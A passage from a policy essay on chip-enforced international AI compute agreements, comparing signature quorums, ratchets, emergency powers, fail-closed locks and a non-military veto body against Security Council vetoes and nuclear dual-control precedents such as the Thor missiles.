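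A simpler option is a *ratchet*, which allows the rules to change only by becoming more permissive. The approvers could get nearly the same effect by never forcing anyone to update, since owners would then install only updates that gave them more freedom. Either approach would reassure a state worried that others might later tighten the rules against it.

A ratchet makes sense only if the first rules are very strict. If they are too loose, nobody can tighten them after an accident, and owners may not install a fix for a security flaw. A fixed compute limit would also become less restrictive as algorithms improve. Aarne and Petrie imagine a strict scheme adopted after an alarming incident. In that scheme, a ratchet would protect users from later abuse but make every mistaken exception permanent.

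They also consider leaving the deadlock unresolved. Since advanced AI could affect everyone, perhaps it should go ahead only if all the major parties consent. This would be easier to accept if the veto applied only to chips used for research, while chips that run finished models had a fallback baseline. Separating the two may be difficult, because much of reinforcement learning consists of running a model, which chips reserved for finished models could still do.

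### Emergency powers

Deadlock is most dangerous just after somebody discovers a new risk. MIRI deals with this by letting the head of the Coalition Technical Body change key thresholds in an emergency. The change expires within 30 days unless the United States and China both approve it in the Executive Council.

Suppose an accident shows that runs of 10²³ FLOP are dangerous. The head can lower the ceiling to that level the same day, without negotiating first, but the old ceiling returns after 30 days unless both states have agreed to keep the lower one. If China agrees and the United States does not, the lower ceiling lapses. The emergency power therefore allows a month to persuade the reluctant state.

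The rule could instead keep an emergency restriction in force until both states agreed to lift it. That would protect better against a real danger, but it would let one official, backed by one state, stop the other state's research permanently. Thirty days is a compromise between these risks. The hypothetical run would lose a third of its planned time, a serious loss that the project could survive.

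If chips enforced the rules, each ruleset would have to expire within days. Otherwise, an operator could keep the old ruleset until an emergency restriction had expired. Replacing rulesets this often would require more signatures and create more chances for something to go wrong.

### What vetoes ended at the Security Council

The Security Council provides evidence of what happens when one party can block a required renewal. In August 2015, with support from both Russia and the United States, it set up a Joint Investigative Mechanism to find out who was using chemical weapons in Syria. *Arms Control Association's Russian Vetoes End Syria CW Probe* reports that after the investigation blamed some attacks on the Syrian government, Russia's ally, Russia rejected the findings and demanded substantial reform.

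The investigation's mandate expired at midnight on 17 November 2017. Three attempts to renew it for a year had already failed. That evening Japan proposed a 30-day extension to allow more time for talks, and twelve of the fifteen members voted for it (UN, 2017), but Russia vetoed it. Russia's ambassador said an extension was possible only if the Council first corrected the investigation's fundamental flaws. Italy then tried to keep the administrative arrangements in place until the end of December (Security Council Report, 2017), but the Council took no further action and the investigation ended.

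Aarne and Petrie's extension rule addresses this kind of failure. At the Council, a 30-day extension needed the same consent as a full renewal, so a member that could block the renewal could also block extra time to discuss it. If nine members could have extended the mandate without the permanent members' consent, the investigation would have continued, but Russia might never have agreed to create it under such a rule.

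Russia's veto of 28 March 2024 ended the panel of experts that monitored sanctions on North Korea. The Security Council had renewed the panel unanimously for 14 years. The United States circulated five drafts in less than four weeks and accepted China's proposal for less frequent reports from the sanctions committee. China also wanted to drop the panel's midterm report, but the final draft kept it and made it confidential, apparently as a compromise. Thirteen members voted in favour, China abstained, and only Russia voted against.

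It is hard to tell whether Russia was objecting on principle or bargaining. It wanted the Council to renew all the sanctions on North Korea every year, which would have allowed any permanent member to end them later. Its ambassador argued that the panel was biased and that the sanctions no longer suited the situation. According to the UN summary, the American representative said the reason was that the panel had begun to report on Russia's own violations of the sanctions. Because Russia's demand and the panel's work both concerned the sanctions, Russia could present a condition for its vote as an objection of principle. A signatory that wanted concessions over a training run could do the same.

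The sanctions survived because they had no expiry date. The mandate of the panel monitoring them ended on 30 April 2024, but states remained legally bound to enforce the sanctions and the committee overseeing them continued to operate, according to *Arms Control Association's Russia Ends North Korean Sanctions Panel*. Russia could end the monitoring, but not the sanctions, by blocking one vote. This is an argument for giving inspectors under an AI agreement a permanent mandate, even if the permissions they monitor expire often.

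These cases are weak evidence of how often vetoes cause trouble, because they are all vetoes that ended something. The 14 years of unanimous renewals suggest that a scheme with a veto can work for a long time and then fail when relations between its members change.

The Council's veto is also milder than a mandatory signature in one respect, because a permanent member has to vote against a resolution to stop it. China abstained on both the Syrian extension and the North Korean panel, and neither abstention blocked the draft. If a chip needs the scientific agency's signature, the agency can stop a run by doing nothing. Designers could copy the Council by letting a mandatory signatory sign an abstention, which would lift its veto without counting as an approval.

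### Reversing the default

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran used a different rule, designed to stop a veto from protecting Iran if it broke the agreement. The deal suspended UN sanctions in return for limits on Iran's nuclear programme. UN News (2025) explains that, under paragraph 11 of the resolution endorsing the deal, a party to it could notify the Council of a significant breach. The Council then had 30 days to vote on a resolution to *continue* the suspension. If that resolution failed, the old sanctions came back automatically, an arrangement called "snapback".

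This reversed the effect of the veto. Russia and China could block a new resolution imposing sanctions, but the snapback didn't need one. To keep the sanctions relief, they would have had to pass a resolution, which Britain, France or the United States could veto. Russia and China had accepted this arrangement in advance, since the Council unanimously adopted the resolution that created it (UN, 2015).

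France, Germany and Britain triggered the snapback in August 2025. On 19 September, four members voted to continue sanctions relief and nine voted against, according to the UN summary, so the resolution failed without anyone needing to veto it. An attempt to extend the deal failed a week later by the same vote, and the sanctions returned at the end of September.

An AI agreement could include a similar rule. A developer might have permission to train models for a year, but if a signatory reported a serious breach, the permission would end after 30 days unless the signatories voted to keep it. This would move the veto from those who want to protect the accused developer to those who want to stop it, so a hostile state could end permission for a run that had broken no rule.

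The sanctions returned in law, but Russia and China argued that the three European states had no right to trigger the snapback and that all the sanctions had ended in October 2025. The restored sanctions committee works by consensus, so the two countries could stop it from functioning. *Security Council Report's June 2026 Monthly Forecast (2026)* reports that they opposed updates to the sanctions list and rejected candidates for the committee's panel of experts. The dispute also delayed the Council's monthly programme and the appointment of chairs for its other committees. *The National's Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee (2026)* reports that the restored committee still had no chair and no panel in September 2026.

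A week later Russia and China vetoed a renewal of the panel's mandate, though eleven members supported it, according to *Anadolu Agency's Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session (2026)*. Britain said the sanctions remained in force without the panel. The United States said it would push for a monitoring panel outside the Council, according to *The National's US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions (2026)*. In December 2026 Iran still insisted that the resolution had expired, *Tehran Times' Iran rejects UN Sec. Gen.’s report on expired resolution 2231 (2026)* reports.

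The snapback therefore prevented a veto only at the step it covered. Appointing experts and updating lists needed further agreement, which the same two countries could withhold. Chips might avoid this problem, because a lock that closes when a permission ends doesn't depend on a committee. But states could still dispute whether the complaint was valid. If the software accepted a notice from any one signatory, the lock would close before they had settled the dispute, and the losing side might look for ways to break it.

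### Failing closed and failing open

The remaining choice is what a chip does if it receives too few signatures. A chip that fails closed stops computing, and one that fails open continues. In the table, the quorum can't be met without the missing signature.

| Why the signature is missing | Chip fails closed | Chip fails open |
|---|---|---|
| A body has found a real hazard | The dangerous run stops | The dangerous run continues |
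| A body is still reviewing the file | The developer waits | The run may finish before the review does |
| A body wants an unrelated concession | The developer loses money until someone gives in | Withholding the signature achieves nothing |
| A body has lost its key or its connection | A safe run may stop | The run continues |
| Someone has cut the connection on purpose | An attacker can sabotage a safe run | The developer can avoid a refusal |

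A chip that fails open keeps running until it receives an explicit order to stop. Petrie prefers licences that lapse because of this weakness. A lock that fails open does not restrain a developer willing to hide its chips. Inspectors or a cloud company could still enforce a stop at a declared data centre, where somebody can physically switch off the machines.

Failing closed works even if the chip is hidden, but it turns every administrative failure into a shutdown. The damage depends on what the chips are doing. A training run can save its progress and resume later, so a week's pause delays the work and costs money but doesn't usually destroy it. A hospital that uses a finished model to read scans may not be able to wait a week. That suggests failing closed for large training runs and using something like a baseline ruleset for everyday operation, as far as the hardware can separate the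 two.

A grace period before the chips stop would prevent many accidental shutdowns, but it would also let a developer keep computing after a refusal. The cluster in the invented case performs about 5.6 × 10²³ operations a day. A 14-day grace period would allow another 7.8 × 10²⁴, nearly eight times the ceiling in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues. Even two days would exceed that ceiling. Ending the grace period as soon as a chip received a signed refusal could avoid some of this, but a developer who expected a refusal could disconnect the chips from the network and use the remaining time. For large clusters, the grace period would therefore have to be very short, and the signatories would need staff or deputies available at all hours.

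## What would a non-military veto add?

A mandatory signature from a non-military body would help most if the other signatories tend to make the same mistakes and this body doesn't, but a civilian body may make them too.

*d/acc* appears to be the only published design that reserves a signature for a non-military body, but Buterin doesn't say directly why he wants one. Elsewhere in the essay, he argues that armed forces are the most likely cause of a catastrophe with superintelligent AI, because they are willing to do frightening things and easily make mistakes. He cites the past half-century of biosecurity and the use of AI in Ukraine and Gaza. These examples are thin support for the claim that armed forces are the *most* likely cause, and the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face came from a company's own tests.

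Buterin does not name his three international bodies or say who would appoint and pay them. The comparison of candidates below is therefore an analysis of the idea, and its error rates are invented.

His condition also excludes very little, because most major international bodies, with exceptions such as NATO, are civilian. The three signatories could be the UN system's nuclear, health and telecommunications agencies, all of which governments control.

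### What counts as non-military

Defining a non-military signatory by its mandate and chain of command would let in the CIA, which is a civilian agency outside the US Defense Department, as well as OpenAI. A treaty would have to exclude intelligence services and AI developers separately.

A body could also formally qualify as non-military while half its staff were on loan from a defence ministry. Aarne and Petrie suggest checking for links to intelligence agencies among workers at the factories that make guarantee processors. A treaty could require the same checks for a signatory's staff and bar defence ministries from funding the body.

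The signatory needs some protection from the governments it might refuse. In February 2026 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a deadline to accept unrestricted military use of its Claude models. ExoBrain's *weekly AI news* (2026) reports that the threats included labelling the company a "supply chain risk" and compelling it under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct private industry. Anthropic was defending its own terms of use rather than holding a treaty key, but a signatory's staff and computers also have to be in some country, and that country's government might have similar powers. Legal immunity for the staff and dividing the key among offices in several countries would both help.

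### When the states make the same mistake

The earlier example with five signatories assumed that their mistakes were independent. Suppose instead that four of the five are state regulators who always reach the same conclusion. Together they approve 20% of dangerous runs and refuse 10% of safe ones, so requiring all four of their signatures gives no more protection than requiring one.

Rival states could all wrongly approve the same training run. If China and the United States both have large projects, each may approve the other's run to get its own approved, even though a Chinese regulator might otherwise be glad to refuse an American one. Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) argues that the supposed military and business advantages of leading in AI give every state a strong incentive to break a moratorium. The same incentive could make every state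 lenient when it reviews a run. They could also all miss the same flaw in the safety case.

If the scientific agency is added as a mandatory fifth signatory, with the same error rates as the states but independent mistakes, a dangerous run goes ahead only when the states and the agency both wrongly approve it. The probability of that is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. A safe run also needs both approvals, so the probability that it is refused is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19%. If the agency instead copies the states half the time and judges independently the other half, both probabilities fall midway between these figures and the states' own 20% and 10%.

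| The mandatory fifth signatory | Dangerous runs approved | Safe runs refused |
|---|---|---|
| Always copies the states | 20% | 10% |
| Copies them half the time | 12% | 14.5% |
| Judges independently, as accurately as they do | 4% | 19% |
| Judges independently, but approves 40% of dangerous runs and refuses 30% of safe ones | 8% | 37% |

This calculation does not depend on whether the fifth body is civilian. A defence laboratory in a neutral country would work just as well if its mistakes were independent, and a civilian ministry that followed its government's line would add nothing.

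The agency's signature needs to be mandatory here. Under a quorum of four out of five, the states could approve every run without the agency, and the error rates would stay at 20% and 10%. This is the opposite of the earlier result, where raising the quorum worked better than giving one body a veto because the five bodies made independent mistakes.

An agency that lacks independence prevents fewer dangerous runs, but one that lacks expertise blocks many more safe runs for each dangerous one it prevents. If ten of 1,000 proposed runs are dangerous, the independent and equally accurate agency prevents 1.6 dangerous runs on average and blocks 89 more safe ones, or about 56 safe runs for each dangerous one. An agency that copies half the time halves both numbers, so the ratio stays the same. The less accurate agency blocks about 220 safe runs for each dangerous one it prevents.

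### People who bear the risk without a say

States could also approve a dangerous run even if they understood the risk, because most of the harm would fall on other people. Suppose a run would bring the four states benefits worth 100, with expected losses of 40 for their own people and 160 for everyone else. The states would gain 60 overall, but the world would lose 100. Better tests wouldn't change their decision. Roughly four-fifths of the world's population lives outside the United States and China.

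This seems a stronger reason for adding a signatory than the chance of a shared error, because it applies even if the states are competent and honest. It supports adding a body that answers to people outside the four states, but not particularly a civilian one, since a science ministry in one of those states would count gains and losses much as its defence ministry would. Including such an outside body raises the separate question of how states without frontier AI should be represented.

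### Who could hold the key

No existing organisation has the mandate, the staff and the independence for this job. The table compares five kinds of candidate.

| Candidate | Mandate | Who appoints it | Who pays | Expertise in AI | Access to secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian ministry or safety institute | Regulating or testing AI | Its own government | Its own government | Strong in a few countries | Good at home, poor abroad |
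| International technical agency | Inspection and standards | Member states | Member states | Could be strong, but would take years to build | Whatever the states agree to |
| Health or humanitarian organisation | Public health, or victims of war | Member states or its own members | Mostly governments | Weak | Poor |
| Scientific panel | Judging evidence | Governments, the UN or academies | Usually its host | Strong, but often part-time | Depends on security clearances |
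| Representatives of affected populations | Interests of the people at risk | Elections, a lottery or civil groups | Would need a public fund | Would need advisers | Probably the worst |

The candidates to hold the veto that have the best access tend to be the least independent. A national safety institute can examine secret material because its government trusts it, but it depends on that government for its budget. It might judge foreign runs well if foreign developers let it in, but they have the least reason to. A scientific panel has a similar problem if its members need security clearances, because the state that grants the clearances can choose its own reviewers.

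An international technical agency looks like the most practical choice. Belfield and others already want one for monitoring, and its inspectors could gather evidence for the veto as part of that work. Some drafts would give such a body considerable power over the rules. Under Article IV of *If Anyone Builds It*, for example, a technical secretariat could change the compute thresholds. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes an authority that would certify particular operations, such as running one named model on one type of server, and issue the code for them, and chips would run only that code. That authority could block unapproved training, but an approved model would work equally well for a hospital and an army.

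A non-military agency would still need help from the security services. Aarne and Petrie expect national intelligence services to look for hidden chips and report violations to the international body, much as they do with nuclear programmes. But these services could also keep quiet about their own country's violations. Even if the agency judged declared runs quite independently, it could still rely mainly on the states it was meant to check to find out about undeclared ones.

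Health and humanitarian organisations have more public trust but know little about AI. They can also be wrong for a long time. Buterin criticises the World Health Organization (WHO) for taking years to acknowledge that Covid spreads through the air. The WHO also depends on money from the states it might have to refuse. The International Committee of the Red Cross can visit prisoners and cross front lines because warring governments regard it as neutral, and it could lose that access if it vetoed a great power's AI project.

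Representatives of affected populations would most directly address the problem of uncounted losses. It is fairly clear who they should be for a surveillance system, but a training run that might harm anyone affects everyone, and no group can claim to speak for the whole world.

Sastry and colleagues say that the signatories should have an incentive to assess a run's risk accurately, but that is hard to arrange for any of these bodies. The public would blame an agency for a disaster it approved but would rarely notice a useful model it blocked, so the agency would lean towards refusing. If it earned a fee for every approval, it would lean towards approving. Charging the fee on every application, whether approved or refused, would avoid this second bias. At the assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the chips for the invented run cost about $86 million for 90 days, so a 1% application fee would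 raise about $860,000, perhaps enough for a few specialists to review the file.

### Vetoes against military use

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) make a related proposal in *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*. They want universities, funders and model repositories to have vetoes against the "militarization" of AI, though they don't discuss compute treaties. Their veto would apply to transferring and deploying research, not to doing or publishing it. A university committee could, for instance, refuse to license face-recognition software to a government that would use it to track an ethnic minority.

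Some argue that ethics reviews accomplish little because everyone involved can pass the responsibility to someone else. Institutions that turn down military money also lose ground to those that accept it.

A simple mathematical model illustrates this argument by giving the enforceable share of responsibility among n actors as αⁿ⁻¹/n, where α is the chance that each actor coordinates with the others. With the default values of six actors and α = 0.95, the share is 0.95⁵/6, or 13%. The default values for the disadvantages and benefits of restraint imply that competing institutions settle at a restraint of 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. Harm, on a scale from 0 to 100, is 100 × (1 − D × ρ × r), where D is the amount of ethics documentation, ρ the enforceable share and r the restraint. Even with full documentation (D = 1), the harm is 98.

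To represent a veto, the model sets the enforceable share, ρ, to 1 and restraint, r, to the level the veto requires. If that level is 0.8, the harm falls to 20. If the veto raised restraint to 0.8 but left the enforceable share at 13%, the harm would still be 90. Most of the improvement therefore comes from assuming that everyone obeys. The model can't show that a veto would be enforceable against an army, which is the main doubt about using one.

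The best precedent for a non-military veto is the American institutional review board. The government required these boards after the Tuskegee study, in which public health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. A board includes members from outside science and can stop a study on human subjects before it begins. Institutions obey this civilian veto because they would otherwise lose federal research money. A government running its own AI project has no funder above it that could enforce a veto this way.

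Sahoo and colleagues also cite the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which can refuse to certify that a state is meeting its obligations but has to refer violations to the UN Security Council. They call the consequences automatic but concede that states with a veto on the Council can shield themselves and their allies. The Council's record on Iran and Syria fits that concession much better than it fits the claim of automatic consequences.

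### Capture, competence and accountability

Sahoo and colleagues accept that hostile governments or other interests might capture a veto body. They would limit its scope, publish its decisions, allow appeals and review each veto every year. They also argue that some risk of abuse is better than no constraint on military use. That argument is more persuasive for a university committee than for a body that can stop every large training run. The four states would have reason to capture such a body, and the error rates would then return to 20% and 10%. Anyone who wanted to stop all development would also have reason to capture it, and would then block every run.

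A committee inside the agency would be harder to capture than a single director. One example in the paper has eight members: three researchers, two experts in ethics or policy, two community representatives and a lawyer. A veto requires five votes, so the community representatives would need three allies to block anything, although the paper also says that affected communities should hold the veto.

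The university committee's voting rule would have the opposite effect on a chip that needs the agency's signature. Five committee members have to agree to *refuse* a project, so a tie lets it proceed. The paper also treats a failure to decide on a military grant within 30 days as permission. If five members had to agree to *sign* a training licence, a tie would stop the run. A treaty that copied the committee would need to specify whether refusing or signing requires the majority.

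Sahoo and colleagues would address the lack of expertise by combining technical and community members and providing training, independent lawyers and pay of perhaps $50 to $100 an hour for community representatives. This would help people discuss as equals how a surveillance system affects them, but it wouldn't enable them to find a flaw in a 300-page safety case. The agency would still need its own evaluators for that.

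Accountability is harder to arrange internationally. Sahoo and colleagues suggest fixed terms, public meetings and placing veto bodies inside democratic institutions. A university or national funding agency can do this, but there is no world parliament to supervise a global veto body, and much of the evidence about a frontier run would be secret. That body could at least publish how each member voted, the general reason for a refusal and what evidence it could not see. It could publish the full reasons years later, once the model was obsolete.

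A non-military body might also block defensive work. A model that can break into networks can also help defenders find and repair weaknesses before attackers exploit them. Sahoo and colleagues would exempt legitimate civilian uses but provide no exemption for defensive military ones. Aarne and Petrie consider using chips to verify that a new military system is only for defence, such as a drone whose AI refuses to attack. They call this among their most speculative ideas and admit that even defining defence is difficult, because a state might regard a strike on missiles inside enemy territory as defensive. This distinction would be even harder to make before training, when nobody knows what the model will be used for. The agency should therefore judge how likely a run is to cause a catastrophe, whoever has paid for it.

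### Exempting the armed forces

The veto would add little if military computing were exempt. Buterin expects governments to exempt their own armed forces, and companies that work closely with them, by default. The European Union's AI Act, for example, does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Policy discussions of military and civilian AI also tend to be separate. SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, reviews them in separate sections of its yearbook, and Afina and Paoli (2025) look to civilian AI governance for lessons for the military.

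With such an exemption, the developer in the invented case could sign a defence contract and carry out the same run on the same chips without the scientific agency's approval. Even a small exemption would allow runs of this size. If a state exempted 5% of a million governed chips, its armed forces could carry out two such runs at the same time. A cap on the exemption would have to be extremely low, because about 100 H100s running for a year at the speed assumed for the invented cluster would reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the ceiling in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues.

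A government that orders companies to shut down can easily exempt its own laboratories. Buterin's all-or-nothing signatures would make such exemptions harder, because the signatories could not keep military chips running while they paused everyone else's.

But this only works if military chips contain the lock. A state that makes its own chips could leave it out of the ones it supplies to its armed forces. Buterin would rely on random inspections to check, and these would have to include military sites. He also aims to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99%. *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders' Call* (Basu, 2026) reports that he still favoured a cut of that size in March 2026. During the pause, the remaining 1 to 10% could belong mostly to armed forces, the actors he fears most.

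A critic called the pause naive without military enforcement. According to Coinlive, a cryptocurrency news site, Buterin agreed that it would be daunting but replied that almost every proposal for dealing with strong AI is difficult. The criticism also applies to the non-military signatory, which can only withhold its signature. If a state removes the locks from its chips, only other states can respond with sanctions or force.

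Another approach is to monitor military computing. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* describes a system that would track how much compute each country uses for military AI, much as inspectors track nuclear material. It also warns that software leaves nothing to weigh or count, and that the Biological Weapons Convention has gone decades without working verification, partly because the technology has both civilian and military uses. Monitoring only military computing would leave the opposite gap, since a state could call its military training civilian.

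Even without exemptions, a veto over training would not control how armed forces use finished models. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about models that already existed, so vetoing a new training run could not have settled it.

### Weaker forms of the veto

The scientific agency could have a veto that only delays a run, that it can use only on stated grounds, or that the other signatories can override. States might accept any of these more readily than a full veto.

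| Form | If the agency alone sees a real hazard | If its refusal is groundless | What the chip would accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full veto | The run stops | The run stops | Only the agency's signature |
| 30-day delay | The run starts late unless others change their minds | The developer loses 30 days | The agency's signature, or proof that 30 days have passed |
| Stated grounds only | The run stops if the hazard is on the list | An appeal panel can cancel the refusal | The agency's signature or the panel's |
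| Open to override | The run stops unless the states insist | The states can override it | The agency's signature, or a special override signed by all four states |

How well an override works depends on whether the states reconsider. In the earlier example, the four states make the same mistakes as one another and the agency judges independently. If the states override every refusal of a run they have already approved, 20% of dangerous runs are approved and 10% of safe ones are refused, just as they would be without the agency. But suppose each refusal leads the states to review the run again from scratch, with the same error rates as before. They would then override 20% of the agency's correct refusals and 90% of its mistaken ones. The signatories would approve 0.2 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2), or 7.2%, of dangerous runs and refuse 1 − 0.9 × (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9), or 10.9%, of safe ones. Compared with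 having no agency, they would block about seven more safe runs for each additional dangerous run prevented, whereas under the full veto they would block 56.

That tradeoff is much better if the second review is independent, which would be hard for officials who have already signed. Different people would have to do it, after reading the agency's reasons and perhaps after new tests. States that had traded approvals would have little interest in a fresh review.

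A delaying veto also depends on persuasion, but the states can wait it out instead of voting publicly to overrule the agency. The 30 days would be useful if evaluators could run another test in that time, or if publicity made one of the states withdraw its approval. The delay would cost the developer about $29 million if all 20,000 chips stood idle. The agency would also need a limit of one delay per stage, or it could repeat the delay until it amounted to a full veto.

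Limiting the veto to stated grounds protects developers from a refusal over an unrelated dispute. Sahoo and colleagues want credible, documented risks to trigger a veto, not speculative ones. That standard would make it very hard to refuse a training run before the first checkpoint. It would be useful to allow a refusal at any stage if the developer had withheld evidence, because the agency could then insist on seeing the test data before it signed.

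These limits could also be combined. The agency might be able to delay any run once for 30 days, and stop it for longer only on a listed ground, subject to appeal. The same four states could not hear the appeal, because they would be judging an objection to their own decision. The appeal panel would need separate members and its own key, and whoever appointed those members would have considerable influence over the final decision.

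## What do nuclear dual-control arrangements show?

Advocates of joint approval often point to nuclear weapons, which no single officer is supposed to be able to fire. Sastry and colleagues cite the locks on those weapons as a precedent for their start switch. But "dual control" covers several arrangements. Some stop one officer from acting alone, and a few have let one government stop another. As far as public records show, no government has ever let a rival block it from using its own nuclear weapons. Joint approval by the United States and China would give each country roughly that power over the other's AI.

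### Two people carrying out one order

The *two-person rule* requires at least two qualified people to be present whenever anyone has access to a nuclear weapon. The US Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of its handbook on nuclear weapons, adds that each must be able to notice if the other does something wrong or unauthorised. Under the US Air Force's *Air Force Instruction 91-104 (Two-Person Concept)* (2013), a crew may break the rule in an emergency that immediately threatens people's safety or the weapon's security.

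Missile crews worked in a similar way. The National Park Service's *EWO Countdown* describes the procedure at Delta One, a launch control centre for American missiles. Two officers would have checked that a coded launch order was authentic, opened a small red safe and taken one key each.

Both officers served in the same air force and received the same order. They had to confirm that the order was real, but only the president could decide to use the weapon. The second officer was there to guard against a mistake or a rogue colleague. For the invented training run, the equivalent would be a rule that two employees of a regulator must act together to use its signing key. That would make the key harder to misuse but give the other four bodies no say.

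### A lock that needs a code

The Department of Defense defines a *permissive action link* as a device that prevents anyone from arming or launching a nuclear weapon without entering a prescribed code. The definition includes no requirement for a second person. The department's handbook treats the two-person rule separately, as a matter of procedure. Sastry and colleagues merged the two when they wrote that permissive action links require several authorised individuals to unlock a weapon.

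The Nuclear Weapon Archive, a reference website, describes permissive action links (locks on nuclear weapons) that need two different codes, entered simultaneously or close together. Bellovin's *Nuclear Weapons, Permissive Action Links, and the History of Public Key Cryptography* describes the links more simply as "combination locks". A two-code lock checks only whether the codes are correct, so it requires two people only if no one person knows both.

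President Kennedy's advisers understood this when he ordered the locks for weapons in Europe. *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (White House, 1962) contains his order and a memorandum from his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, who explained that any level of command could hold the combination. If the president held it, nobody could arm the weapon without him. But in a crisis the commanders could give it to the American officer guarding the weapon, and then control would be no tighter than without the lock.

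Wiesner listed four possible aims for the locks, in order of difficulty:

- stopping a single psychotic individual
- meeting the legal and political requirements for American control
- preventing American or allied troops from using the weapons without permission during a crisis or a battle
- making a weapon useless to a group or foreign power that had seized it

He thought the available locks would probably be decisive against an individual and would deter troops. He didn't think they could fully achieve the last aim unless the weapon destroyed itself when somebody tried to bypass the lock. Kennedy chose the broadest of five options, which covered weapons held by American as well as allied forces. In his memorandum, Wiesner estimated that the work would cost about $23 million and finish in August 1964.

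The Department of Defense manual *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996) claims only that permissive action links *delay* unauthorised use. A delay is useful because it gives the owner time to recover the weapon. The links are therefore a fairly good precedent for chips that stay idle without a licence, but a poor one for approval by several independent bodies, because a single body with the only key to a chip could use the same kind of lock.

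### Thor, a missile with two national keys

The American and British governments each held a key to the Thor missiles that the United States supplied to Britain. Thor had a range of 1,500 miles and a 1.44-megaton warhead. *The Other Other Missiles of October* (Twigge and Scott, 2000) describes how the Royal Air Force (RAF) came to operate 60 of them, stationed in groups of three around four main bases.

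Under the agreement of 22 February 1958, contained in the UK government's *Exchange of Notes* (1958), Britain would own the missiles, provide the sites and supply the crews, while the United States would keep full ownership, custody and control of the warheads. The two governments would decide jointly whether to launch. The agreement would last at least five years.

The British government wanted the key partly for its effect on voters. The opposition was attacking the government over American nuclear operations in Britain, and Twigge and Scott report that at one stage the government asked for a paragraph "which would at least appear to give the UK some physical control". Harold Macmillan wrote in his *Letter From Prime Minister Macmillan to President Eisenhower* that it was very important to reassure the public that British forces would operate the missiles. Newspapers later printed pictures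 of an American major with the keys around his neck, and of a Thor switch marked "War" and "Peace". Time magazine explained that the pictures were meant to reassure.

Launch orders would have reached the squadrons by two separate routes. The American officer took orders from Strategic Air Command through an American air division in Britain, and the British crew took theirs from the Air Ministry through RAF Bomber Command. The British key started the launch sequence and the American key armed the warhead, so the British officer alone could have launched the missile only with an unarmed warhead, and the American alone could have armed the warhead but not launched the missile.

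The two vetoes weren't equally strong. Only one American took part in each launch, so Twigge and Scott think it virtually inconceivable that the United States could have overridden a British refusal. They are less sure that Britain couldn't have overridden an American refusal, because the missiles never had permissive action links and British crews might have found a way to arm them. They found no suggestion that any crew considered doing so.

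The equipment also had faults. In 1960 a British officer accidentally armed a Thor by leaning on the American keyway. Technicians began fixing all the missiles, and Britain later learned that a certain combination of accidents could once have launched many American missiles at the same time. A former launch officer recalled that finding ways around the two keys was "a game we all played", apparently to improve the system. By the missile crisis of October 1962, engineers seem to have removed the risk of an accidental launch.

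### How the Americans lost separate custody

The original plan kept the warheads apart from the missiles until a crisis. This gave the United States physical control, but it was slow. Crews would have needed 57 hours to make Thor ready if the warheads were at Lakenheath, an air base in eastern England, 24 hours if they were at the main missile bases, and 15 minutes if they were already fitted. British intelligence expected only 24 hours' warning of a heavy Soviet attack, so the government decided in May 1960 to fit the warheads permanently.

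American law still required American custody. Twigge and Scott quote a message to the US secretary of state, Christian Herter, pointing out that the American claim to exclusive custody had become strained. If holding one firing key amounted to exclusive custody, the ally with the other key could claim it too. Some British politicians also disliked the arrangement. One member of parliament complained in Hansard (1958), the record of parliamentary debates, that it suggested British personnel could not be trusted with the warheads.

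The first Thor missiles became available in June 1959, the deployment was complete in April 1960, and the last missiles came off station in August 1963. The decision to end the deployment had little to do with the two keys. The defence minister, Peter Thorneycroft, argued that Thor was expensive and could never be satisfactory for retaliating after a Soviet attack.

Thor shows that two governments can physically share control of a weapon for several years. It is much weaker evidence of what would happen if they disagreed, because neither government ever ordered a launch. The missile crisis raised doubts about whether the political decision would have reached the crews in time. The head of Bomber Command, Kenneth Cross, said he repeatedly tried to contact the Air Ministry and got no answer, though another senior officer remembered continuous communication.

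Britain's veto also covered only the missiles that Britain owned. Documents in the National Security Archive, a research collection in Washington, show that the United States would not accept a veto over its own nuclear forces, even those based in Britain, if it thought it had to retaliate quickly. Britain had to rely on consultation for these forces, and *A matter of joint decision* explains that the Murphy-Dean Agreement of June 1958 set out the procedure. In 1983 Lord Kennet asked what a similar British key for American cruise missiles would cost. The minister replied that Britain had owned and manned Thor, then turned to the cost of providing 160 cruise missiles (Hansard, 1983). He seemed to mean that having a key depended on buying the missiles.

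### NATO sharing and the Multilateral Force

NATO's nuclear sharing works similarly, with allied aircraft and American bombs. The Department of Defense's 1996 manual describes two chains of orders. NATO commanders instruct the allied unit that would deliver the weapon, and American commanders instruct the American unit that guards it. The guards hand over the weapon only after valid orders have arrived through both chains. An ally can refuse to fly a mission but can't start one, because the American unit holds the bomb.

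This separation was weaker around 1960, when some allied aircraft stood on alert with American weapons already loaded. OpEdNews' *The U.S. Nuclear Presence* (2020) reports that a congressional committee asked whether the United States had legally "lost possession" of the weapons. The State Department sent an official to look at typical storage sites, but he got no farther than Paris. NATO's commander, General Lauris Norstad, objected to an inspection by the United States alone, according to a memorandum in the National Security Archive. The American official could not get into the sites even though American soldiers guarded them, so a foreign inspector presumably could not have either.

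The host countries wanted more influence as well. Italy sought "control in the use" of any nuclear weapon on its territory, according to another National Security Archive collection. The United States stationed Jupiter missiles in Italy and Turkey, then removed them after the Cuban crisis. *Pot Pie Withdrawal*, a history of the removal, reports that both countries resented being informed rather than consulted. Although they helped operate the missiles, they had little influence over whether the missiles stayed.

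In the early 1960s the United States proposed to share more through the Multilateral Force, a NATO fleet of 25 surface ships carrying 200 Polaris missiles. The participating countries would own the fleet together, and each ship's crew would come from several of them. The American government hoped this would satisfy West Germany's wish for a larger nuclear role without giving it weapons of its own.

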